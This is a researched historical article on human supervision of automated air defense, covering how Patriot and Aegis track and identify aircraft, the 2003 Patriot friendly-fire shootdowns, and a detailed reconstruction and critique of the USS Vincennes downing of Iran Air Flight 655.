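# The Patriot Friendly-Fire Shootdowns and the USS Vincennes: Lessons for Human Supervision of Automated Air Defense

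## How air defense works when a computer tracks and a person supervises

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot computers showed an incoming missile where there was none, and the crews accepted this. The computer aboard Vincennes had correct data on the airliner, but the crew misread it. Soldiers call the mistaken killing of their own or allied forces fratricide, or friendly fire. The term covers the two jets but not the airliner, which was civilian.

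In all three cases, a computer turned radar signals into tracks on a screen, and people at consoles could hold fire. How much control this gave them depended on what the computer did by itself, what it showed them, and what happened if nobody acted.

### The two systems and their crews

Patriot is the US Army's main defense against aircraft and missiles, and 18 countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, a profile by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Its basic unit, the battery, has a radar, a power plant, up to eight launchers and an engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter that is the only part with people in it during a battle. AFCENT, the US Air Force command for the Middle East, lists the crew as a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist. The officer authorizes fire and an enlisted soldier launches the missile, according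 to the U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019), an article on the enlisted operators' job. Under the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), an early field manual, one console operator starts and follows engagements, and the other makes sure that the battery doesn't fire at friendly aircraft. Up to six batteries report to a battalion control center, which has no radar of its own, so the tactical director and assistant there work from the batteries' data. Authority to fire rests above the battalion. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience around Army air defense, wrote that Patriot units work under the operational control of the Air Force. In March 2003, however, a battery could fire on its own authority in self-defense.

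Aegis, the combat system of Vincennes, connects a long-range radar to computers, large display screens and missile launchers. The crew operates it from the combat information center, the room in a warship where people read sensors and direct weapons. Rear Admiral William Fogarty described the watch of 3 July 1988 in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The captain's principal adviser on the air war, radio call sign Golf Whiskey, sat to his left and coordinated air defense for the whole force. Another officer, the anti-air warfare coordinator, was responsible for the ship's own air defense. Below them, an identification supervisor worked out whose aircraft were in the sky, a tactical information coordinator passed ranges and altitudes over the internal voice circuit, and a missile system supervisor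 handled the weapons. The captain had the authority to fire, and his primary duty under the rules of engagement (the orders on when a unit may fire) was to defend his ship. The launch took three people. The anti-air warfare coordinator gave the order to "take" the target, the missile system supervisor pressed a button marked "firing authorize", and the captain turned a key.

### Detection, tracking and classification

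The 1987 manual describes Patriot's logic in unusual detail, though it was written before upgrades enabled the system to engage ballistic missiles. The computer steers the radar beam electronically across an assigned sector of sky, without rotating the antenna. The crew can narrow that sector or shut off the transmitter. Shutting it off also destroys any Patriot missile already in flight.

Once the radar holds an object steadily, the computer opens a track, which is a numbered, running record of the object's position, speed and altitude. The battalion's computer compares tracks from all the batteries and merges those that belong to the same object. An operator can delete a track, but the radar will probably find the object again if it is still in the searched sector.

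Classification means identifying a track as an aircraft, a tactical ballistic missile (a short-range rocket on a ballistic path, such as a Scud) or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions and so threatens the battery directly. The computer relies on radar measurements, mainly speed and flight path. The people in the shelter see only a symbol and some numbers. In Hawley's outline of the process, they can add outside information and context, such as a report from headquarters or knowledge of which friendly aircraft are due home.

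### Identification and IFF

Patriot's computer also scores each track to assess whether the object is friendly or hostile. A track gains points for behavior that planners have entered as friendly, such as using a safe-passage corridor or giving a valid reply to a radio query. It loses points for behavior entered as hostile, such as crossing prohibited airspace or jamming the radar. Every few seconds, the computer converts the total into a label: friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. It has separate sets of point values for peacetime, heightened alert and war, so the same flight can get different labels depending on which set is in use. The crew can turn automatic scoring off and label each track by hand, or leave it on and override individual labels.

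Aegis left more of this to people. When Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, he stressed that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that this decision was "still a matter for human judgment". On Vincennes, then, the label on the big screen came from an operator's report.

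Both systems draw on IFF, short for identification friend or foe. Equipment working with the radar transmits a coded query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code of its own. The query comes in several modes:

- Modes 1 and 2 carry numerical codes for military aircraft. The crew cannot change a Mode 2 code in flight.
- Mode 3 serves air traffic control. Controllers assign a flight a four-digit code, and both civilian and military aircraft can send it. A companion signal, Mode C, reports altitude.
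- Mode 4 is military and encrypted, so a valid reply requires the right equipment and the current key.

A valid Mode 4 reply comes close to proving that an aircraft is friendly. After receiving one, Patriot's computer relabels the track "true friend" even if an operator has marked it hostile. Replies in the other modes are much weaker evidence. Fogarty rated Mode 3 the least reliable because every aircraft can send it, and he recorded that Iranian military aircraft had replied in Modes 1, 2 and 3 and had at times flown along civilian air routes.

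A missing reply is even weaker evidence than a reply. An airliner carries no Mode 4 equipment, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode 2, so an innocent airliner would not answer in either mode. A friendly fighter does not reply if its transponder fails, if the pilot has switched it off, or if someone loaded the wrong key before takeoff. The ground equipment that sends the query can also fail. Attackers often do not reply either. The Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships on 18 April 1988 answered in no mode all day. The weight an operator should give to a missing reply therefore depends on the base rate, meaning how common real threats are among all the objects the system detects.

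### Decision, launch and intercept

For each track that it may engage, Patriot's computer works out whether the object threatens a place on a list of defended assets, and how long the crew has left:

time left to launch = time for the target to reach the asset − flight time of the interceptor

The computer ranks the threats in a queue, updates it every second, and predicts where a missile launched at that moment would meet each target. If a jet is 60 seconds from an airfield and a missile needs 25 seconds to meet it there, the crew has 35 seconds to launch. If subtracting the missile's time from the jet's gives a negative number, the jet could reach the airfield before the missile could reach the jet.

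What happens next depends on the mode. A person is in the control loop if the system fires only with that person's authorization, and on the loop, a position also called supervisory control, if the system fires unless the person stops it. Full autonomy, in Hawley's definition, leaves no human guidance and no ability to intervene. Patriot can run in either of the first two ways, and its screens and queue are much the same in both. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a target and waits for the operator to authorize a launch. In automatic mode, which its designers adapted from an older defense against nuclear missiles, the computer counts down and fires unless the operator stops it.

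Under the 1987 manual, the crew or the battalion could set the "operator override time", the minimum time a target stays on display before an automatic launch, anywhere from 0 to 30 seconds. At 30 seconds, a person has some chance to query headquarters. At zero, the computer fires as soon as its other conditions are met, so a supervisor can veto (stop) the engagement only while the target is still out of range or after the missile is in the air. The crew is on the loop by definition, but it has little more influence on the launch than it would have with a fully autonomous weapon.

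In that manual, the U.S. Army preferred the automatic mode because it expected future battles to be intense. But Hawley recalled that when the first batteries entered service in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode at all. The two accounts may describe different years, but either way the choice of mode was a matter of policy as much as engineering.

Just before launch, the computer picks a launcher and sends a last IFF query. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the engagement, and a valid reply in Mode 1 or Mode 3 puts it on hold. If the IFF equipment is down, the computer skips this check and proceeds. After launch, the radar tracks both the missile and the target. The original Patriot missile sends what it detects to the ground computer, which sends back steering commands. The newer PAC-3 missile turns on its own seeker near the target and destroys the target by hitting it. A person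 can still abort the missile in flight if they notice a problem in time.

### The two errors

An air defense crew can shoot down something it should have spared or let through an attacker that kills the people it was protecting. Both errors are hard to reduce at once because the scores Patriot gives attackers and friendly aircraft overlap. Attackers tend to score low and friendly aircraft high, but a damaged friendly jet outside its corridor with a dead transponder can look much like an attacker. If planners require more evidence before the computer applies the label "hostile", some attackers get through as "unknown", but requiring less evidence makes some of the damaged jets targets.

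Commanders make the same trade openly through weapons control status, an order that governs which labels the computer may act on. In automatic mode the rules in the 1987 manual come to this:

| Status | Track labeled hostile | Track labeled unknown | Track labeled friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Computer may fire | Computer may fire | No fire |
| Weapons tight | Computer may fire | No automatic fire | No fire |
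| Weapons hold | No automatic fire, but an operator may fire by hand | No automatic fire | No fire |

The manual recommends "hold" for the greatest protection of friendly aircraft and "free" for the greatest chance of hitting enemies. None of these orders helps if the label is wrong. A friendly jet labeled "hostile" is a legitimate target under "tight", Patriot's default setting.

The Navy had recently made the opposite error in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back. The United States then revised its rules of engagement. Crowe summarized the change as meaning that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot before responding and had an unambiguous responsibility to protect their crews. This made another attack like the one on the Stark less likely, but it also meant that captains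 would sometimes have to fire on an aircraft that had not yet attacked, based on a judgment of its intentions.

Such judgments are harder than they sound because airliners can far outnumber attacking aircraft. According to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control center in the week ending 13 July 1988. The last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been about five months earlier, on 2 February. If a crew had applied a test to every one of those flights that mistook only one airliner in a thousand for an attacker, it would have flagged nearly two airliners that week.

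Better information can reduce both errors at once. Fogarty considered visual identification from another aircraft the only sure way to tell a friendly or commercial plane from a hostile one, but noted that the United States had too few aircraft in the region to provide it continuously. More time would also help, but a ship or battery close to an enemy airfield has very little.

A slow or overloaded crew can let an attacker through in semi-automatic mode, where it must approve each shot, or let a mistaken launch go ahead in automatic mode, where it must veto the shot to stop it. Automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, weakens the protection in both modes, because an operator who trusts a wrong label may authorize the shot or fail to veto it. Hawley had doubts about automatic mode but did not want to abolish it. He argued that a large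 salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people who insist on approving each shot or who supervise too closely.

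## The downing of Iran Air 655 on 3 July 1988

Magnetic tapes aboard Vincennes recorded radar and computer data second by second, along with most of the buttons that operators pressed. A courier took the tapes off the ship two days after the shootdown, and analysts at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, used them to reconstruct the flight. Fogarty's report for the U.S. Department of Defense presents that reconstruction alongside the crew's testimony. The analysts could not recover what the captain, Will Rogers, and the senior officers beside him did at their consoles. Fogarty's list of the ship's recorded circuits does not include its internal voice lines, so the evidence for much of what crew members said to each other is their own recollection.

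Times here are in Greenwich time, which the Navy marks with a Z and which was three and a half hours behind Iranian time. Distances are in nautical miles.

### The Gulf after the Stark attack

Iraq and Iran were at war, and each attacked merchant ships to hurt the other. Iraq stepped up its air raids on Iranian oil facilities and tankers in May 1987, and the attack on Stark came on the 17th. That September the United States issued a notice asking all pilots in the region to listen on the distress frequencies and identify themselves when a warship called.

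The revised rules of engagement still required a crew to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile and firing, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Other guidance pushed crews toward using that exception. A standing order for the Middle East Force, parts of which dated from before the Stark attack, stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." It listed a suicide attack as the most serious threat and warned that the attacker would probably seem to be operating normally until the last moment. A separate instruction required ships to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An airliner leaving Iran was therefore suspect from the start, and flying normally was not enough to clear it. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, had the labeling instruction corrected after the shootdown.

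In the month before 3 July, US ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and 125 of those challenges went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Crews were therefore probably used to finding that an aircraft they challenged was Iranian and military. The figures don't measure the odds that an unknown aircraft was military, because crews had no reason to challenge airliners they had already recognized.

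On 25 June, Iran moved at least one and possibly three F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. F-14s flew from there every day until 2 July, when the cruiser Halsey warned one away. The task force had told its ships that the move increased the threat to allied aircraft. The threat to ships was less clear. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, wrote that there was no intelligence that Iran had fitted its F-14s with anti-ship missiles, although analysts thought it possible. The crew of Vincennes also knew that Iranian F-14s had been answering IFF queries in Mode 2 with the code 1100, and that intelligence officers expected some kind of attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Airline schedules got less attention, and the task force first sent them to its ships on 28 June.

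### The fight with the gunboats

At about 0330Z on 3 July, the crew of the US frigate Elmer Montgomery saw seven armed boats of Iran's Revolutionary Guard approaching a Pakistani merchant ship. There were soon 13 boats, and at 0411Z the crew heard explosions to the north. The commander of the destroyer squadron sent Vincennes to investigate. At about 0615Z the crew of Vincennes's helicopter reported that one of the boats had fired at them, and Vincennes and Montgomery headed for the boats at high speed. Two boats turned toward the ships. Rogers asked for permission to fire, received it at 0641Z, and opened fire two minutes later.

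Cox gives a less flattering account of how the cruiser got there. Rogers had already moved Vincennes 50 miles off its assigned station that morning, and the squadron commander had countermanded the move. The boats were in Iranian waters when they fired a short burst ahead of the helicopter, probably as a warning. Vincennes then crossed into those waters against standing orders. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, did not know this when he gave permission to fire. The fuller text of the U.S. Department of Defense report confirms that the ship entered Iranian waters, a finding the Pentagon cut from the version it released in 1988. The rules did allow a ship to pursue attackers into Iranian waters while they remained an imminent threat, and Fogarty judged that Rogers had applied them correctly.

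The battle was still going on when the airliner took off. At 0650Z a shell stuck in the cruiser's forward gun. The tactical action officer, who was directing the surface fight, put the rudder hard over at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information center. The ship leaned 32 degrees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, a report on the inquiry's release in August 1988.

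Rogers kept his own display on the boats, which he considered the more immediate danger, and left the air picture to his air-war adviser, known as Golf Whiskey. For the Gulf deployment, he had put his best air-defense officer in that role, which left a less experienced officer as anti-air warfare coordinator, a job he had not finished qualifying for. Golf Whiskey also had to talk to the task force by radio about both the boats and the aircraft.

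### From takeoff to impact

Iran Air 655 left Bandar Abbas at 0647Z, 27 minutes late, with clearance to climb to 14,000 feet. Its route to Dubai followed Amber 59, an airway 20 miles wide at the Bandar Abbas end. By the time Vincennes fired, the ship had maneuvered to within a mile of the airway's centerline, so an airliner on its normal route was heading almost straight for it.

| Time | Range (miles) | Altitude (feet) | Speed (knots) | IFF code | What people said, or later recalled |
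|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0647Z | 47 | 900 | not given | Mode 3, 6760 | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy". Several people later recall hearing that Iranian fighters had taken off. |
| 0648Z | 44 | 2,500 | 232 | Mode 3, 6760 | The identification supervisor looks for the flight in the airline schedule. |
| 0649Z | 40 | 4,000 | 303 | Mode 3, 6760 | The crew sends its first warning, to an "unidentified Iranian aircraft". |
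| 0650Z | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | Mode 3, 6760 | The identification supervisor reports a Mode 2 reply and a possible F-14. Golf Whiskey tells the task force that an F-14 is inbound. |
| 0651Z | 29 | 7,000 | about 350 | Mode 3, 6760 | Golf Whiskey tells the task force that the ship intends to fire at 20 miles. An officer calls out "possible COMAIR". |
| 0652Z | 20 | 10,000 | 360 | Mode 3, 6760 | The crew warns an "Iranian F-14". One operator later recalls a descent that began between 25 and 20 miles. |
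| 0653Z | 16 | 11,230 | 371 | Mode 3, 6760 | Golf Whiskey recalls continuous reports of falling altitude. An air controller recalls 7,700 feet at 15 miles. |
| 0654Z | 12, then 8 at impact | 12,370, then 13,500 | 380, then 383 | Mode 3, 6760 | Rogers turns the firing key at 0654:05. The identification supervisor recalls 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots. |

The figures for 0649Z come from the warning the crew read out that minute. The other figures come from the ship's data or from warnings that matched it.

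The airliner never descended before the missiles hit it. The Vincennes crew's recorded warnings to it gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Someone on the ship was therefore reading out correct, rising altitudes until the airliner was about 20 miles away, although some shipmates later remembered it as already descending by then.

The 7,800-foot figure is harder to explain. Several operators gave that altitude, or one close to it, for around the time of the launch, and Vincennes repeated it in a message that evening. Fogarty traced one operator's memory of 7,800 feet to the moments after the impact, because the falling wreck passed through that height about 33 seconds after the first missile hit. That may explain what some people remembered, but it can't explain reports made before the launch. Fogarty concluded that Rogers was getting correct altitudes until the aircraft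 was about 15 miles away, at roughly 0653:45. Crowe put the first report of a descent 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire.

### The Mode 2 reply

The identification supervisor read IFF replies on a remote control indicator, a box separate from his main console. The box showed replies from only one band of distance at a time, called the range gate. When he selected a track, the gate moved to the track's position but did not follow the aircraft from there, so he had to shift it by hand.

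According to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, he selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved toward the ship on his screen, but the gate stayed near the airfield. If a military aircraft parked there answered the ship's query, its reply would appear to come from the airliner. A parked aircraft more than 40 miles away would normally be too low for its signal to reach the ship. But that morning, a layer of air close to the sea was bending radio waves along the surface and extending their range, an effect called ducting.

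Fogarty could not say which aircraft had replied, but named an F-14, an F-4 and a C-130 transport as possibilities. The witnesses disagree on how often this happened. The air warfare coordinator and an air controller said they too had seen code 1100, and another operator remembered a Mode 2 reply at 20 miles. Crist concluded that the ship had received the signal only once, while Crowe allowed that it might have received it twice.

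The main computer, by contrast, queried tracks automatically once a minute and tied each reply to a particular track. For the airliner, it recorded only Mode 3, code 6760. The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again after hearing about Mode 2 and got only a Mode 3 reply, but he remained convinced that it was an F-14. The missing Mode 2 reply did not rule out an F-14, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes answered in Mode 3, but it left him without his best evidence for that identification.

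In his endorsement for the U.S. Department of Defense, Crowe argued that the reading was not a critical error. Without it, he wrote, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. This may be true of Rogers, but the label also influenced people outside the ship. Within about a minute of the report, an operator had tagged the track "F-14" on the large display and Golf Whiskey had passed the identification to Less in Bahrain. Less listed it among his reasons for agreeing to the engagement. He had no usable live data link to Vincennes, so he couldn't check the identification.

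### The change of track number

Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474. The frigate Sides, about 18 miles to the northeast, was also tracking it, and at 0648Z reported it as number 4131 over Link 11, the radio network the ships used to share tracks. The computer on Vincennes matched the two tracks, adopted 4131 and sent a message to drop 4474. The tactical information coordinator remembered noticing the change while the airliner was still more than 30 miles away.

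At 0651Z the British warship Manchester joined the network and used the old number, 4474, for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles to the southeast. During the next minute an operator on Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds. The data for that track read 110 miles, 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

Cox wrote that Rogers asked for an update on 4474, the track number he had first known, and was told "TN 4474 is descending, speed 450 knots". In Cox's account, the answer was true but described a US Navy jet descending to a carrier.

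The U.S. Department of Defense report supports only part of this story. It confirms that track number 4474 had moved to another aircraft and that somebody aboard the ship looked at that track at about the right time. But it does not record Rogers asking the question, anyone answering it, or the second aircraft descending. Cox lists two sources, Fogarty's report and a 2012 history by David Crist, so the exchange presumably comes from Crist's book.

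Fogarty wrote that no "track crossover problem" had occurred because no two aircraft had shared track number 4131 during the period. This leaves open whether the reuse of 4474 misled anyone. The tapes also cannot show whether Rogers selected 4474 himself, because his console actions are missing.

The best evidence for Cox's version is the speed. Two members of the crew remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, and the ship reported 445 in its message that evening. The airliner never flew much faster than 385 knots before the missiles hit it, while the other aircraft was flying at 448. Fogarty does not explain the higher figure in his opinions on the air engagement. A mix-up over the track number would explain it, along with some of the reports of a descent. This reconstruction is plausible, but the inquiry did not make it a finding.

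### Altitude on the displays

Rogers and his senior officers faced four large screens, each 42 inches square. They showed the Gulf from above, with a symbol for each track and a line for its course and speed. An operator could attach a short label, such as "F-14", to any symbol. The screens could not show altitude in real time, so a climbing airliner and a diving fighter on the same course looked alike.

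To find an aircraft's altitude, someone had to select its track and read a number on a small console display called the character readout. The officers needed to know whether the number was rising or falling, which meant reading it twice and remembering the first value. Crowe later recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

The screens could also make the airliner's route look odd. Golf Whiskey's display showed Amber 59 as a single line and did not indicate that the airway extended ten miles to either side. The aircraft was a little over three miles from the centerline when the missiles hit it, well inside the airway. Rogers nevertheless found its position suspicious, because the airliners he had seen before had kept to the center.

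Because the large screens did not show altitude, the officers depended on spoken reports. So many people had connected to the main voice circuit that its quality fell, and the crew had to switch between two circuits. Operators did not always follow the standard procedure for saying whom they were calling. One remembered announcing on another circuit that "the contact" was decreasing in altitude, without giving a track number.

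The reports of a descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator. He testified that he had used every gap on the circuit to keep the officers from forgetting the aircraft while they fought the boats. Crist noted that the coordinator's own readout would have shown a steady climb, so he could not have been reading it correctly. Fogarty suggested that in the excitement the coordinator had called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or had swapped the two numbers. The coordinator's testimony fits that idea fairly well, since he remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, and a run of "eleven, ten, nine" could be a closing range in miles or a falling altitude in thousands of feet. However, such a mix-up does not explain the figure of 7,800 feet. Navy medical advisers offered a psychological explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which a person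 unconsciously fits the data to the attack he expects.

Golf Whiskey had a readout directly in front of him but passed the reports on to Rogers without checking it. He later told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", and that he had worked with these people and trusted them.

### The unanswered warnings

Rogers gave the aircraft's silence as one of his reasons for firing. Sources differ on the number of warnings. Fogarty's summary lists five on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one, Cox counts seven and three, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci spoke of 12 in all, according to the Los Angeles Times. By both Fogarty's and Cox's counts, most of the warnings went out on the military frequency. The task force had told crews in its briefing for arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on that frequency.

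That leaves three or four calls that the pilot had some chance of hearing. He was in the busiest part of a short flight and had to talk to air traffic controllers, so Fogarty thought he was probably not listening to the distress frequency. If he was listening, he still had to work out that the calls were for him. At 0651Z, for example, the cruiser's crew addressed an "unidentified aircraft" and gave its course, speed and altitude. None of the cruiser's warnings that Fogarty quotes included the transponder code 6760, which the pilot had set himself and could have recognized at once. Sides did include the code in the last warning on the civilian frequency, less than a minute before the launch.

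The crew could not easily have reached the pilot through air traffic control either. The ship kept its only radio for civilian frequencies on the distress channel, and changing the radio's preset frequencies could take more than an hour. Challenges could also endanger airliners. On 8 June, a British Airways flight landing at Dubai obeyed a US warship's order to turn and nearly hit another airliner.

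Both ships also tried to warn the aircraft by illuminating it with fire-control radar. Fighters usually carry a receiver that alerts the pilot to such a beam, but airliners normally do not, so the airliner did not react. Its failure to respond was weak evidence of hostility, since an airliner unaware of the warnings would have kept coming, as an attacker would.

### The time available

Golf Whiskey had told Less that Vincennes would fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles. Rogers held off at that point because the ship had detected no radar signals of the kind an F-14 would give off. But he did not want the aircraft to get much closer than 10 miles, where his defensive missiles became less effective and an attacker might already be in range to fire.

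At 380 knots, an aircraft covers about 0.106 miles a second:

10 miles ÷ 0.106 miles per second ≈ 95 seconds

Rogers could not use all of that time. After he turned the key, other crew members needed 17 seconds to complete their steps before the first missile left the ship. To launch at 10 miles, he therefore had to decide within about 78 seconds of the aircraft passing the 20-mile mark. By then it would still be nearly 12 miles away. The missile took another 21 seconds to reach the aircraft.

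The reports of a descent came near the end of that period. If the first one reached Rogers 20 to 30 seconds before he decided, the aircraft flew only two or three miles in between, but there was still time to check whether it was descending. Between 16 and 10 miles the airliner climbed about 1,700 feet in just under a minute, or roughly 30 feet a second. Two readings taken ten seconds apart would have shown it about 300 feet higher. Rogers was busy with the boats and relied on others to read the numbers, so in practice the check fell to Golf Whiskey or the air warfare coordinator.

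To authorize a launch, the coordinator had to choose a weapon on his console, but he kept pressing the wrong buttons, and each time the system responded with "SELECT WEAPON". Meanwhile, the missile system supervisor pressed a button requesting a guidance radar more than 20 times without success, because the coordinator had not completed his part. The coordinator found the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key.

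### The doubts on Vincennes and Sides

Two people aboard Vincennes came close to identifying the flight. One of them, the identification supervisor, checked the airline schedule at 0648Z, a minute after takeoff, but found no match. The schedule did list Iran Air 655 on Sundays, and 3 July was a Sunday. Cox blames the miss on the flight's late departure, a difference in time zones and the darkness of the room.

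About three minutes later another officer noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and told Rogers and Golf Whiskey "possible COMAIR", using the Navy's term for a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. Fogarty's timeline records no follow-up, and Crowe wrote that nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label. The warning a minute later was addressed to an "Iranian F-14".

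The crew of Sides had a better idea of what the aircraft was. One operator read an altitude of 7,000 feet and a Mode 3 code, and judged the aircraft to be a "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for this regular Iran Air service. He and a colleague said they had told the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another witness said that by 0653Z people in the frigate's combat information center were shouting about a commercial aircraft.

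The captain of Sides, Commander David Carlson, had also decided that the track was no threat. He told U.S. Department of Defense investigators that the track would not pass close to his ship and was giving off no radar signals, that F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and that earlier flights had behaved the same way. He noted its altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane in the west.

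Cox writes that Carlson thought the aircraft was an airliner but did not say so because he assumed the Aegis cruiser had better information. The testimony in Fogarty's report supports only the narrower claim that Carlson judged the aircraft harmless. A later U.S. Naval Institute case study suggests that he realized it was an airliner only as the wreckage was falling. Whichever account is right, Carlson's doubts did not reach Rogers. Sides was already under Rogers's tactical control, and its radar had recorded the same climb as the cruiser's.

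## The dispute over the cause and the Navy's research on decisions under stress

### The official verdict

Fogarty signed his report on 28 July 1988, 25 days after the shootdown. He concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computer. He also concluded that Rogers had acted prudently given what his crew told him, that nobody in the Navy had been negligent, and that Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly fairly low over a battle. He recommended no disciplinary action.

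Crist and then Crowe reviewed the report before it went to Carlucci. The Department of Defense published their endorsements with it, and the two men disagreed about how much the crew's mistakes had mattered.

Crist thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". He gave Golf Whiskey a non-punitive letter of censure, a private reprimand, for passing the report to Rogers as fact without checking it.

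Crowe reviewed the errors one by one and found none of them critical. He wrote that an attacker might fly in an airway to hide, so the airliner's position proved little. An aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could also have attacked, so the correct altitude would not have cleared the airliner either. At the news conference he said that even taken together, the errors "do not change the picture in a decisive way", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. He gave more weight to conditions that Rogers could neither control nor ignore: the fight with the boats, an aircraft from a military airfield coming straight at the ship, the unanswered warnings and the shortage of time. He advised Carlucci to cancel the censure, partly because the publicity meant that the letter could no longer be private, and Carlucci did so.

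Crowe's argument defends the crew, but it also implies that better operators would not have saved the aircraft. Everything on his list was true of Iran Air 655 and could be true of any airliner that left Bandar Abbas during a fight and didn't hear the calls. If accurate readings would have made no difference, the main cause was the rules and the geography. His view is also hard to reconcile with Fogarty's. Fogarty thought the computer's data might have stopped the launch, and he called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. Rogers had already held fire once, at 20 miles, because a piece of evidence was missing, which suggests he was still open to persuasion.

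The officials who said that Aegis had worked as designed also wanted parts of the design changed. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the IFF range gate follow the selected track. After watching a partial reconstruction with Carlucci at an Aegis mock-up on Wallops Island, Virginia, Crowe thought that a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest, and that the captain and his assistants should not have to keep looking back and forth between displays.

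### Scenario fulfillment

Fogarty still had to explain how several people could report a descent while the computer recorded a steady climb. He asked the Navy's Medical Corps for help, and it sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to Bahrain. They arrived after the hearings closed on 19 July, so they had at most nine days before he signed the report.

According to the theory of scenario fulfillment, the Mode 2 report had convinced the tactical information coordinator that the aircraft was an F-14, and stress and fatigue then led him to unconsciously reject data that contradicted the attack he expected. Fogarty added that the tactical information coordinator saw the anti-air warfare coordinator as inexperienced and weak and began to act as a leader himself, and that others accepted what he said. Witnesses recalled that he was yelling toward the end.

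The theory explains why the errors all pointed toward an attack, but it is only a reasonable guess about what happened in that room. Fogarty wrote only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role", and his alternative, a mix-up of range and altitude, does not require anyone to have imagined an attack. Three other people on watch supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached it independently or were repeating the coordinator's error.

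Stress did not affect everyone the same way. The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" was Lieutenant William Montford, according to the U.S. Naval Institute case study. He was standing behind Rogers and testified that he never saw any sign of a descent. Fogarty gave no opinion on whether the operators who remembered a descent were telling the truth.

### The civil aviation inquiry and Iran's case

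The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, sent five experts to investigate independently. UPI (1988) reported that they counted 11 radio challenges. Seven were on the military distress frequency, which the Airbus was not equipped to receive. The other four, three from Vincennes and one from Sides, were on the civilian frequency. Iran Air had told its pilots to monitor that frequency at all times over the Gulf, so the experts concluded that the crew either was not listening early in the flight or did not realize that the calls were meant for them.

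Only one of the requests for identification was specific to the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*, and the Vincennes crew had no way to hear the pilot talk to air traffic controllers. Fogarty agreed that the Navy's standard warnings were ambiguous and proposed wording that included the aircraft's transponder code. Crist rejected it because he considered the task force's own revised warning adequate.

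Iran wanted ICAO's governing council to condemn the United States, recognize an international crime and call for compensation. The council's resolution of 17 March 1989 did none of these things. As reproduced in ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), it deplored an "accidental destruction" that had followed from "errors in identification of the aircraft".

Iran then sued the United States at the International Court of Justice on 17 May 1989, relying at first on two aviation treaties. The two governments told the court in August 1994 that they were negotiating, and they signed a settlement on 9 February 1996, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million to settle this case and others. Of that, $61.8 million was for the heirs of the 248 Iranian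 victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The International Court of Justice (1996) removed the case from its list on 22 February without ruling on fault, so no court has tested either government's account.

### The critics in the United States

Fogarty and his reviewers concentrated on the seven minutes of the flight, while American critics were more interested in how Vincennes came to be fighting gunboats.

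Carlson, the captain of Sides, published his criticism in the Naval Institute's magazine in September 1989. He wrote that officers in the Gulf had nicknamed Vincennes "Robo Cruiser" for its aggressiveness, and he guessed that its crew "hankered for the opportunity to show their stuff", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. He also blamed himself for not pressing for a second look at the IFF data.

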